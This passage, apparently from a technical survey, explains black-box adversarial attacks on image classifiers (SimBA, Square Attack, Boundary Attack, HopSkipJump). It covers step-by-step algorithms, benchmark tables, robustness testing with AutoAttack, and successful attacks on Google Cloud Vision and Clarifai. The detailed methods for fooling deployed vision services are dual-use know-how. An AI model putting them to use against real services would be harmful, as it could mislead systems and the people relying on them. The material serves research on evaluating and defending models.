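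JPEG can discard many of the high frequencies because most of a photograph's recognisable content is in the low ones. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, suspected that networks trained on photographs also respond mainly to low frequencies. They added random noise of a given L2 size to 1,000 ImageNet images and checked how often the label changed. It changed most often with noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies, horizontally and vertically, and least often with unrestricted noise. The lowest eighth contains 28 × 28 waves per colour, or 2,352 of the 150,528 directions.

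SimBA benefits in the same way. Guo and colleagues sampled directions and checked whether adding or subtracting each one lowered the correct class's score on a ResNet-50. At least one sign worked for 98% of the low-frequency directions, but for only 73% of the pixel directions. The score also fell more steeply on average along the low-frequency directions. One of the two signs would nearly always lower the score if the step were tiny, but with a larger step, the curvature of the score can outweigh a weak slope so that both signs raise it. This probably explains many of the failures with pixel directions.

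Restricting the search to low frequencies helps the attack only if they hold a disproportionate share of the gradient's squared length. If the gradient were spread evenly over all frequencies, the lowest 1/64 of the directions would contain 1/64 of its squared length, and a random direction among them would have the same typical slope as any other.

### What the restriction costs

The low frequencies may not contain a usable adversarial example for every image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this with a strong white-box attack restricted to a set number of low-frequency directions. With 2,352 directions, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the changes were about 1.6 times as large in L2 norm. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with 588 directions and on only 56% with 147. The best range of frequencies differs from image to image.

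SimBA's low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT, starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. It still failed on some ImageNet images that the pixel version solved. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, low frequencies offered no advantage. In a targeted attack there, both versions succeeded on every image, with an average of 322 queries for the pixel version and 353 for SimBA-DCT.

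Other attacks can also be restricted to low frequencies. The restriction halved the number of queries in the NES attack, whose targeted version then needed a median of about 12,000. Low-frequency perturbations also get past defences that remove fine detail from the input, such as JPEG compression. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a score-based attack, still draws its noise from the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side of the image, or 9,408 directions.

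The advantage of low frequencies depends on the setting. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that they helped untargeted adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate to defended models, but not between two undefended models. Restricting a white-box attack on one network to low frequencies made its results worse. An attacker with a gradient already has a good direction, and so gains less from limiting the search this way.

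### The ImageNet comparison

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 1,000 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, with s = 0.2 and at most 10,000 draws for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones. The table for untargeted attacks includes three methods that use only labels: the Boundary Attack, a low-frequency version of it, and Opt-attack. Guo and colleagues reported medians only for their own methods.

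| Untargeted attack | Sees | Mean queries | Median queries | Average L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | labels | 123,407 | – | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | labels | 71,100 | – | 6.98 | 100% |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | labels | 30,000 | – | 6.34 | 100% |
| NES | scores | 28,174 | – | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandit, time and tile priors | scores | 5,251 | – | 5.00 | 80.5% |
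| SimBA | scores | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The targeted comparison also includes AutoZOOM, a version of ZOO that reduces the number of unknowns using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images.

| Targeted attack | Sees | Mean queries | Median queries | Average L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 20,614 | – | 11.39 | 98.7% |
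| AutoZOOM | scores | 13,525 | – | 26.74 | 100% |
| SimBA | scores | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

SimBA's L2 size of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 kept steps. The medians are well below the means in most rows because a few difficult images take many queries. This gap matters most for the targeted SimBA-DCT attack, which needs fewer queries than SimBA on a typical image but more on average. SimBA-DCT's quickest success took 36 queries.

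The table supports SimBA's advantage over the other score-based attacks, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. NES needed more queries for the untargeted attack than for the harder targeted one, which suggests that its default settings were a poor fit. The attacks also had different L2 limits. SimBA's perturbation could in principle have reached a size of 20 in 10,000 draws, while the bandit attack's average of exactly 5.00 looks like a fixed limit. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues in the previous section, the bandit attack needed only 512 queries on a ResNet-50, but under a much looser L2 limit.

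The figures for the Boundary Attack, Opt-attack and AutoZOOM come from other papers, and the AutoZOOM figures are for Inception-v3 instead of ResNet-50. Inception-v3 was also harder for SimBA, which needed more than 10,000 queries on some images. On a third network, DenseNet-121, SimBA succeeded on almost every image within 6,000 queries, and SimBA-DCT within 4,000.

### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision returns a list of concepts for an image, with a score for each, but the list doesn't include every concept it can detect. Guo and colleagues therefore defined success as removing the original top three concepts from the top of the list. SimBA kept a change if it lowered the highest score among those three.

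On 50 random images, SimBA succeeded 70% of the time after 5,000 calls, which would have cost $7.50 per image at Google's price. The low-frequency Boundary Attack succeeded 25% of the time with the same number of calls, counting only successes where the change to the image was no larger than the largest in a successful SimBA run. That attack used only labels, so part of the gap comes from SimBA's access to confidence scores.

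In one example, the attack made the service label a picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun", each with a score of 94%. The service had already given "gun" 61% for the original image, so the attack strengthened a mistake the service was already partly making.

### The Square Attack

The L-infinity version of the Square Attack starts from an image that already uses the full perturbation budget. Each round then changes one patch:

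1. Choose a square of the current side length at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose plus or minus at random. Set every value in the square to its original value plus or minus ρ, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Query the new image and keep the patch if the attack's objective has improved.

With ρ = 0.05, red values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.47 in the square become either 0.55, 0.57 and 0.52 or 0.45, 0.47 and 0.42. The attack never tries the values in between. In a linear model, the strongest change under an L-infinity limit moves every value by the full ρ, so the attacker only needs to find whether to raise or lower each one. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that the earlier Parsimonious attack also searches only at the limit, because attacks mostly succeed there.

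Square patches work well against convolutional networks, which apply small filters to groups of neighbouring pixels. Shifting neighbouring pixel values in the same direction can have a large combined effect on a filter's output, while the effects of shifting each pixel in a random direction would mostly cancel.

The L2 version draws its patches differently because the whole image shares one L2 limit, whereas an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately. Under the L2 limit, a stronger change in one place requires a weaker change elsewhere.

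The squares shrink according to a fixed schedule. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, gives the side length h as the whole number closest to

√(p·w²)

where w is the width of the image and p is the share of pixels in the square. In a run of 10,000 rounds, p halves after rounds 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If p starts at 5% on an image 224 pixels wide, the first squares are 50 pixels across. They shrink to 35 after round 10, to 18 after round 200, and to 2 by the end. Large squares change the scores a lot while the perturbation is still mostly random. Later on, a large square would destroy many patches that already work, so smaller corrections are more likely to help.

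### How few queries it needs

In its original evaluation on ImageNet, the Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L-infinity attack. Wang later compared it with three other score-based methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using untargeted attacks, ρ = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. One of the three, ZO-signSGD, estimates the gradient and uses only its signs. Each table cell gives the average number of queries, with the failure rate in brackets.

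| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,763 (13.2%) | 1,335 (8.7%) | 918 (6.5%) |
| Bandit | 1,339 (8.4%) | 854 (3.4%) | 596 (4.6%) |
| ZO-signSGD | 927 (10.6%) | 887 (7.8%) | 687 (2.2%) |
| Square Attack | 217 (0.5%) | 78 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16, the Square Attack finished in fewer queries than the 50 that Ilyas and colleagues used for a single NES gradient estimate. These counts aren't comparable with SimBA's, because a change of 0.05 to every value of a 224 × 224 photograph has an L2 size of about 19, nearly five times SimBA's average in the untargeted test.

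Wang also tried to improve the method. Changing 16 squares per round instead of one doubled the average number of queries on Inception-v3 to 431 and raised the failure rate from 0.4% to 0.9%. When several squares change together, a good change can be lost because the others are bad. Two other schedules for shrinking the squares had little effect on the failure rate, and neither was better on all three networks.

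Later work has changed either the search or the patches. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) used a group of candidate solutions to choose the squares. On the hardest of three networks, this method failed on 1.2% of images and averaged 227 queries, compared with 0.3% and about 197 for the Square Attack. *Superpixel Attack* replaces the squares with areas that follow the content of the image. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) still described the Square Attack as very powerful and as needing a few dozen queries, which is closer to Wang's result for VGG-16 than to the one for Inception-v3.

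### Why masked gradients don't stop it

Suppose a defence keeps the scores constant as long as no input value moves by more than 0.01. PGD then gets a gradient of zero, and so does an attacker who estimates the gradient by finite differences with h = 0.001. The Square Attack moves values by the full ρ, so with ρ = 0.05 it leaves the flat region and can compare scores that differ. It is also less sensitive to a spiky loss surface, because it compares images that are far apart instead of relying on the slope at one point.

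Masking can also arise by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) studied a CIFAR-10 model that gave the correct class a score so close to 1 that rounding turned almost every entry of the gradient into zero. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant doesn't change its labels, but it made PGD much more effective. Without this rescaling, PGD on the usual loss left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, barely below the 81.30% without an attack. The Square Attack lowered this to 47.99%, and PGD on a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the outputs lowered it to 41.16%.

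On another CIFAR-10 defence, the Square Attack was stronger than every gradient-based attack tested. It reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient-based attack and the 52.4% adversarial accuracy that the defence's designers had reported. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming gradient-based attacks as a warning sign.

Random search still needs informative scores. If every patch within the budget gives the same score, it cannot tell which changes help. If a model's outputs are random, the score may improve by chance after a useless change. Croce and Hein averaged each comparison over 20 runs of the model, but on one such defence the Square Attack still left 78.61% of images correctly classified, compared with 48.81% for a PGD attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also warns that black-box attacks can be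 weak against randomised groups of models that mask their gradients.

### Its role in robustness tests

Croce and Hein made the Square Attack part of AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and the Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

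They ran the test on 49 models with published defences. It gave lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. The Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the published figure for 17 models, including all nine MNIST models, where it was also the best of the four attacks or tied for best. On CIFAR-10 it was usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks. It left the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues 53.10% accurate, compared with 44.28% for the better PGD version. Against one defence it left 71.43% of images correctly classified, while the full test left 0.26%, so a failed Square Attack is poor evidence of robustness.

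RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes the Square Attack, as its standard evaluation. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested what each attack in the set contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained models, adding the Square Attack to the other attacks roughly doubled the number of model evaluations but didn't raise the success rate. On a fourth model, whose defence relied on masked gradients, it raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. The Square Attack is therefore mainly useful for checking whether a model masks its gradients.

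The code documentation for *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a separate version for models with random outputs. This version leaves out the Square Attack and averages gradients over 20 runs of the model.

Researchers still use the Square Attack as a gradient-free check on new defences. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) runs it alongside PGD and the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack. Outside image classification, *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded in 24.3% of cases against a malware detector, using 2,847 queries on average, and cites the similar results of gradient-based attacks as evidence that the defence doesn't mask gradients. That evidence is weaker than it would be for an image classifier, because the square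 patches were designed for networks that process neighbouring pixels together.

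## Following the decision boundary with labels alone: the Boundary Attack

SimBA and the Square Attack use scores to tell a slightly better image from a slightly worse one. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, which is usually the same for both. Let f be 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Close to the original image, f(x + h·u) and f(x − h·u) are both −1 for every direction u, so every finite difference is zero. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason label-only attacks must search in a narrow region around the decision boundary.

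Ilyas and colleagues adapted their gradient-estimation attack to work with labels alone, using a substitute for the missing score. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) ran this version on ImageNet in *Guessing Smart*. No run succeeded in fewer than 276,000 queries, and the median was 2.48 million.

Moving away from the original in a random direction until the label changes takes few queries, but the resulting change is far larger than necessary. Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance h. If the angle between the random direction and the shortest path to the boundary has cosine c, the random direction meets the boundary at distance h/c. For a 224 × 224 photograph, c is typically about 1/388, so the crossing is about 388 times as far away as the nearest point.

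The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts with an image that is far from the original and that the model already misclassifies. It then moves this image towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker can stop at any time and use the latest image.

### The algorithm

For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues start from uniform random noise and redraw it if the model gives it the original image's label. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the model assigns to the target class. Targeted attacks still need such an image, and *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes that the attacker has at least one.

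Let x be the original, x′ the current image and r the L2 distance between them. Two step sizes, s_side and s_in, are fractions of r. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random Gaussian number for each input value. Remove the part of this random change that points towards or away from the original, and scale the rest to length s_side·r. Call the result p.
2. Add p to the current image, then pull the result back to distance r from the original: y = x + (x′ − x + p) / √(1 + s_side²)
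3. Move a little towards the original: z = y + s_in·(x − y)
4. Query z. If the label is still wrong (or still the target label), z becomes the current image. Otherwise discard z and start again from x′.

The square root in step 2 comes from Pythagoras' theorem. Since p is at right angles to the line from the original, adding it multiplies the distance r by √(1 + s_side²), and the division reverses this. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.boundary*, a later implementation, uses the same formula. Every image the attack keeps is closer to the original by the fraction s_in, apart from small effects of clipping values to the range 0 to 1.

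The attack works with any yes-or-no test of the model's output, as long as the attacker has an image that passes it. For example, Brendel and colleagues mention testing whether the original class has dropped out of the model's top few guesses or, outside vision, whether a speech recogniser's word-error rate has risen.

### One step with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels with original values x = (0.20, 0.20), and the model mislabels it whenever the first pixel is above 0.48. The closest mislabelled images are just beyond (0.48, 0.20), at a distance of 0.28 from x. The attack has reached x′ = (0.50, 0.60), so its distance from x is r = √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50. If it moved straight towards x, the label would become correct again at a distance of 0.47 from x.

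With s_side = 0.2 and s_in = 0.05, the sideways step has length 0.10. The line from the original to x′ has direction (0.6, 0.8), so the step can go along (0.8, −0.6) or (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose the attack draws (0.8, −0.6).

| Stage | Image | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| Current image x′ | (0.500, 0.600) | 0.500 |
| After adding p | (0.580, 0.540) | 0.510 |
| Pulled back, y | (0.573, 0.533) | 0.500 |
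| Moved inward, z | (0.554, 0.517) | 0.475 |

The first pixel of z is above 0.48, so the label is still wrong and the attack keeps z. The opposite sideways step would have led to (0.405, 0.629), where the label is correct again, so the attack would have stayed at x′. Repeated sideways steps move the image around towards (0.48, 0.20), which it could not reach by moving straight inward.

### Setting the two step sizes

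The attack adjusts both fractions as it goes. For the sideways step, it also queries y, the image before the inward move, and records how often the label is still wrong. This should happen about half the time if the boundary is nearly flat, because the current image is very close to the boundary and every sideways step away from it has an equally likely opposite step that crosses it. A success rate well below half suggests that the step is long enough for curvature to matter, so the attack reduces s_side. If the rate is near half or higher, the attack increases s_side.

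For the inward step, the attack records how often the whole move succeeds. It reduces s_in if the success rate falls below a threshold such as 25%, and increases s_in if the rate is higher. The attack has converged when s_in approaches zero. In the reference implementation in Foolbox, a software library of adversarial attacks, both fractions start at 0.01 and change by a factor of 1.5. The attack stops when s_in falls below 0.0000001, or after 25,000 steps by default.

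When an image has many input values, the inward step eventually has to be far smaller than the sideways step. Suppose again that the boundary is flat. At the start of an attack on a 224 × 224 photograph, the line back to the original runs almost parallel to the boundary. An inward step of length L brings the image only about L/388 closer to the boundary, and a random sideways step of the same length can easily offset that. Near the closest image with a wrong label, the line back to the original meets the boundary at right angles. An inward step then brings the image closer by the full L, while a sideways step typically moves it away by no more than L/388, so the inward steps have to shrink and progress slows sharply towards the end.

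These rules work better for long attacks than for short ones. Brunner and colleagues found that with fewer than 15,000 queries, the success rates were so noisy that adjusting the steps this way made the attack worse. They instead shrank both steps after each run of failures and restored them after a success.

### Comparison with gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three white-box methods: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps to the nearest class boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses thousands of gradient steps to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the model. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks, converted from the squared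 averages they report.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The last three columns are for ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack's median was never more than about 30% above the best result, and it beat the Carlini-Wagner attack on every network except the MNIST one. In targeted attacks, its changes were larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's by 5% on CIFAR-10, 16% on MNIST and 32% on VGG-19.

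An attacker with only labels can therefore find changes about as small as those found with gradients, if queries are unlimited. But the Boundary Attack doesn't always find the smallest possible change. Ten runs on the same image ended in two groups, and the L2 distances in one group were about 1.5 times those in the other.

### The number of queries

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image to converge, averaged over 20 images. A forward pass is one run of the network on an input, so each one is a query. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations, while DeepFool used about 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. At the $1.50 per thousand images that Google once charged, 1.2 million queries would cost $1,800.

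The attack uses most of those queries to make reductions that nobody could see. Brendel and colleagues show the progress of one untargeted attack. The last column here, derived from their results, gives the root-mean-square change per input value on the 256-level brightness scale.

| Queries | Mean squared change | Typical change in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 95 |
| 1,053 | 0.0080 | 23 |
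| 1,828 | 0.00056 | 6 |
| 8,272 | 0.000044 | 1.7 |
| 42,213 | 0.0000061 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.0000012 | 0.3 |

The first 8,272 queries made the change 56 times smaller, and the next 192,000 made it only about 6 times smaller again. At convergence, the median change on ResNet-50 was about 0.08 of a level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the image would round most of it away. The final queries help a researcher measure the distance to the boundary but are little use to someone who submits image files to a service.

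The same pattern appeared in a targeted attack that turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Other images take longer than the one in the table. Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images and measured median L2 distances of 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000, or typical changes of about 24, 21 and 1.8 levels. A hardly visible change took roughly 20,000 queries on a typical image, about a sixtieth of the number needed for convergence. Targeted attacks were much slower, with a median of 40.92, or about 27 levels, after 20,000 queries. The average of 123,407 queries in the previous section's ImageNet comparison corresponded to an L2 distance of 5.98, far above the converged median of 0.12.

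### Defensive distillation

Because the Boundary Attack uses neither gradients nor scores, Brendel and colleagues expected it to work against models that mask their gradients. They tested this on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the scores of a first. Both networks compute their scores with a temperature T during training:

score_i = e^(v_i / T) / Σ_j e^(v_j / T)

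Here v_i is the network's raw output for class i. A high temperature makes the scores more even, so the second network learns large raw outputs. At test time, the defender sets T to 1.

Suppose the raw outputs for two classes are 100 and 60. At T = 20, the scores are 0.88 and 0.12. At T = 1, the second score is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the gradient rounds to zero, much as it did in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein studied. In early tests, distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later restored the rate to almost 100% by applying the attacks to the raw outputs.

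Rescaling the raw outputs doesn't change the label, so a label-only attacker gets the same answers at T = 1 as at T = 20.

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.74 | fails | 0.28 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

These are again median L2 distances. Brendel and colleagues call the distances for standard and distilled networks fairly similar and conclude that distillation doesn't significantly increase robustness. That conclusion fits the 8% increase in distance on MNIST better than the increase of about 50% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, distillation may have moved the boundary somewhat further away, or the Boundary Attack may have stopped further from the smallest adversarial perturbation. Either way, adversarial examples still existed when the gradient attack failed to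 find them.

The experiment doesn't test Brendel and colleagues' claim that label-only attacks are also more robust to randomness in a model. Near the boundary, a randomised model may give different labels for the same image, so the attack could keep a bad step because a single query happened to return an adversarial label.

### Attacks on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition as an online service. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers chose several pictures with a clearly visible logo or face that the service identified correctly, and cropped them to 100 × 100 pixels. The attack received only the name with the highest confidence, and it succeeded if the service reported a different name or none.

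For a few pictures, including ones with Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared change was around 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet networks. For most pictures it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which means a typical pixel value changed by about 8 to 26 brightness levels. Measured by L2 distance, these changes are 100 to 300 times as large as the changes to the first few pictures. Brendel and colleagues describe some of the results as slightly noisy and most as nearly indistinguishable from the originals. They report neither a success rate nor a number of queries, so the test shows that the method can fool a commercial model but not how reliably or efficiently.

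Brunner and colleagues later attacked Google Cloud Vision with an improved version of the method. They counted the attack as a success if the top label contained the word "bear" and no label hinted at a person. After 346 queries, the service labelled a picture of a person "bear", though the change to the picture was still visible. In another picture, the attack removed the label "pedestrian" and related labels after 1,000 queries.

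### How much label-only attacks matter in practice

Brendel and colleagues argue that decision-based attacks are much more relevant to deployed systems than score-based ones, because those systems rarely reveal scores. Later papers often agree. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) calls the label-only setting the most realistic threat model, though it then describes label-only and score-based attacks together the same way.

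The commercial tests give this argument little support. Both Clarifai and Google returned confidence scores, but the researchers' attacks did not use them. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reports successful attacks on Clarifai's models using class probabilities. An attacker who can see scores has no reason to ignore them, since score-based attacks usually need far fewer queries.

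Other systems don't let outsiders send queries at all. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detection software and describes simple changes made without queries as more practical there. Brendel and colleagues give autonomous cars as an example of a system that reveals only its decisions, but an attacker would still need a way to feed thousands of chosen images to a car's neural network.

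Real attackers may also gain little from making the smallest possible change. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that they don't need to keep their changes imperceptible and usually have to defeat a whole system, not just the model. Chen and colleagues consider label-only access the most practical threat model, but they call the Boundary Attack impractical because it needs many queries.

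The argument best supports the claim that the method applies widely. Any classifier that answers queries must return some decision, so a provider can't block label-only attacks by withholding scores. The method is also useful for testing defences, where the researcher owns the model and can run many queries.

### Where the method wastes information

The Boundary Attack is most clearly wasteful after it rejects a step. If a sideways step crosses a nearly flat boundary, the opposite step will probably stay on the wrong-label side. Instead of trying that step, the attack draws a new direction at random, regardless of which earlier directions worked or failed. Brendel and colleagues suggested using recent successes and failures to choose new directions.

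*Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling* (Shi, Han and Tian, 2020) did this by averaging the directions that had failed since the last success and shifting new draws the opposite way. The attack also made larger random changes to pixels that still differed greatly from the original. With the same number of queries, it made smaller median changes than other decision-based attacks on four image datasets. HopSkipJump, covered in the next section, uses rejected samples to estimate the gradient's direction.

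The Boundary Attack also treats every pixel independently, although neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. Brunner and colleagues tested three ways to choose better directions:

- **Smooth noise.** They replaced independent noise with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics that contains mostly low frequencies.
- **A mask.** They multiplied the random change at each pixel by the current difference from the original. Where the two images already match, any new change is one that the attack must later undo.
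- **A surrogate.** They tilted the random directions towards the gradient of another network.

The targeted attacks on Inception-v3 used 1,000 ImageNet images. An attack counted as a success if the L2 distance from the original image fell below 25.89, which is equivalent to changing every color value by about 13 brightness levels.

| Sampling | Success after 5,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries |
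|---|---|---|
| Original Boundary Attack | 17% | 33% |
| Smooth noise | 31% | 57% |
| Mask | 22% | 44% |
| Surrogate | 19% | 38% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 85% |

Smooth noise and the mask together account for most of the gain, and neither requires another model. The surrogate was a poor match for the target, since a direct transfer attack with it succeeded on only 9% of images. It still helped a little because the attack checks every proposed step against the target, so a misleading gradient only slows it down. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), later decision-based attacks reduced queries by one to three orders of magnitude.

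## Estimating directions from labels: HopSkipJump and ray search

The Boundary Attack uses each label only to decide whether to keep one random step. Later label-only attacks send a batch of small random probes and combine the returned labels into an estimate of a good direction. HopSkipJump probes around a point on the decision boundary to estimate which direction leads most directly away from the correct label. Ray search looks for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is nearest.

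### How HopSkipJump works

As in the previous section, let f(x′) be 1 if the attacker wants the label of x′ and −1 otherwise. Chen and colleagues start from an image with f = 1 and repeat three steps. In round t:

1. Run a binary search on the line between the current image and the original. Stop at a point x_t that is almost on the boundary but still has f = 1.
2. Query B points x_t + h·u_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and average the directions, each multiplied by its result: ĝ = (1/B) · Σ f(x_t + h·u_b) · u_b
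3. Move from x_t along ĝ by r/√t, where r is the distance to the original. Halve the step until the new image has f = 1.

The margin S is zero on the boundary, so for small h, f gives the sign of the slope of S along u_b. A probe that returns the correct label is as useful as one that returns a wrong label, because its direction enters the average with its sign reversed.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the original is (0.20, 0.20), the model mislabels any image whose first pixel is above 0.48, and the current image is (0.50, 0.60). The binary search stops at (0.480, 0.573), which is 0.467 from the original. The attack then sends four probes.

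| Probe direction | f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | 1 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | −1 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | 1 | (0.28, −0.96) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | −1 | (0.96, 0.28) |

The average is (0.66, −0.12), close to the ideal direction (1, 0). A step of length 0.467 leads to (0.939, 0.490), and the next binary search returns to the boundary at (0.480, 0.310). The distance is now 0.301, and the minimum is 0.28. A single step of the Boundary Attack reduced the distance only from 0.500 to 0.475, though with far fewer queries.

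For a 224 × 224 photograph, each binary search takes 26 queries. Round t uses 100√t probes, so the first round uses 100 and round 25 uses 500. Because the binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side, more than half of the probes tend to return 1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average result from each f before computing the sum.

The probes are tiny, with h = r/d. At a distance of 40 from the original, a probe changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0002 of a brightness level. An attacker who can submit only ordinary image files would need larger probes.

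### What the bias theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the bias of ĝ. Suppose x_t lies exactly on the boundary, and the gradient of S changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then the cosine between the expected value of ĝ and the true gradient ∇S is at least

1 − 9L²h²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

This approaches 1 as h shrinks, so the average of many estimates points along the gradient. Choosing h = r/d cancels the factor d², so the bound doesn't get worse for larger images.

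The theorem describes the average over infinitely many probes, so it doesn't show how accurate an estimate from 100 probes is. It also assumes a smooth gradient, which many neural networks lack because they are built from piecewise-linear functions.

A second theorem shows that, with two classes and exact gradients, the whole procedure moves the image towards a point where the line back to the original meets the boundary at right angles, and that it converges there. The nearest point on the boundary has this property, but other points can have it. The proof requires steps of size r/t^a with a strictly between ½ and 1, and the attack uses a = ½, just outside that range.

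### Distances at fixed query budgets

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, an early ray search method, with at most 25,000 queries per image. The table gives median L2 distances for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, all classified by ResNets.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
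| | OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. After 20,000 queries, its change to the image was equivalent to about half a brightness level per value in untargeted attacks and about 7 levels in targeted ones. On MNIST, its advantage had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries (a distance of 1.48 against 1.50).

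HopSkipJump also has an L-infinity version, which steps along the sign of ĝ. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, its median perturbation was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, compared with 0.234 for the Boundary Attack.

On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched white-box attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the untargeted version took 10,000 to 15,000 queries to match the distance of a white-box attack on the harder, targeted task. The targeted version did not reach that distance within 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that targeted runs can get stuck because they start from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

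### The distance to the boundary as a function of direction

OPT, by Minhao Cheng and colleagues, treats the attack as a search over directions. For a direction θ from the original image x, define

r(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ C(x)

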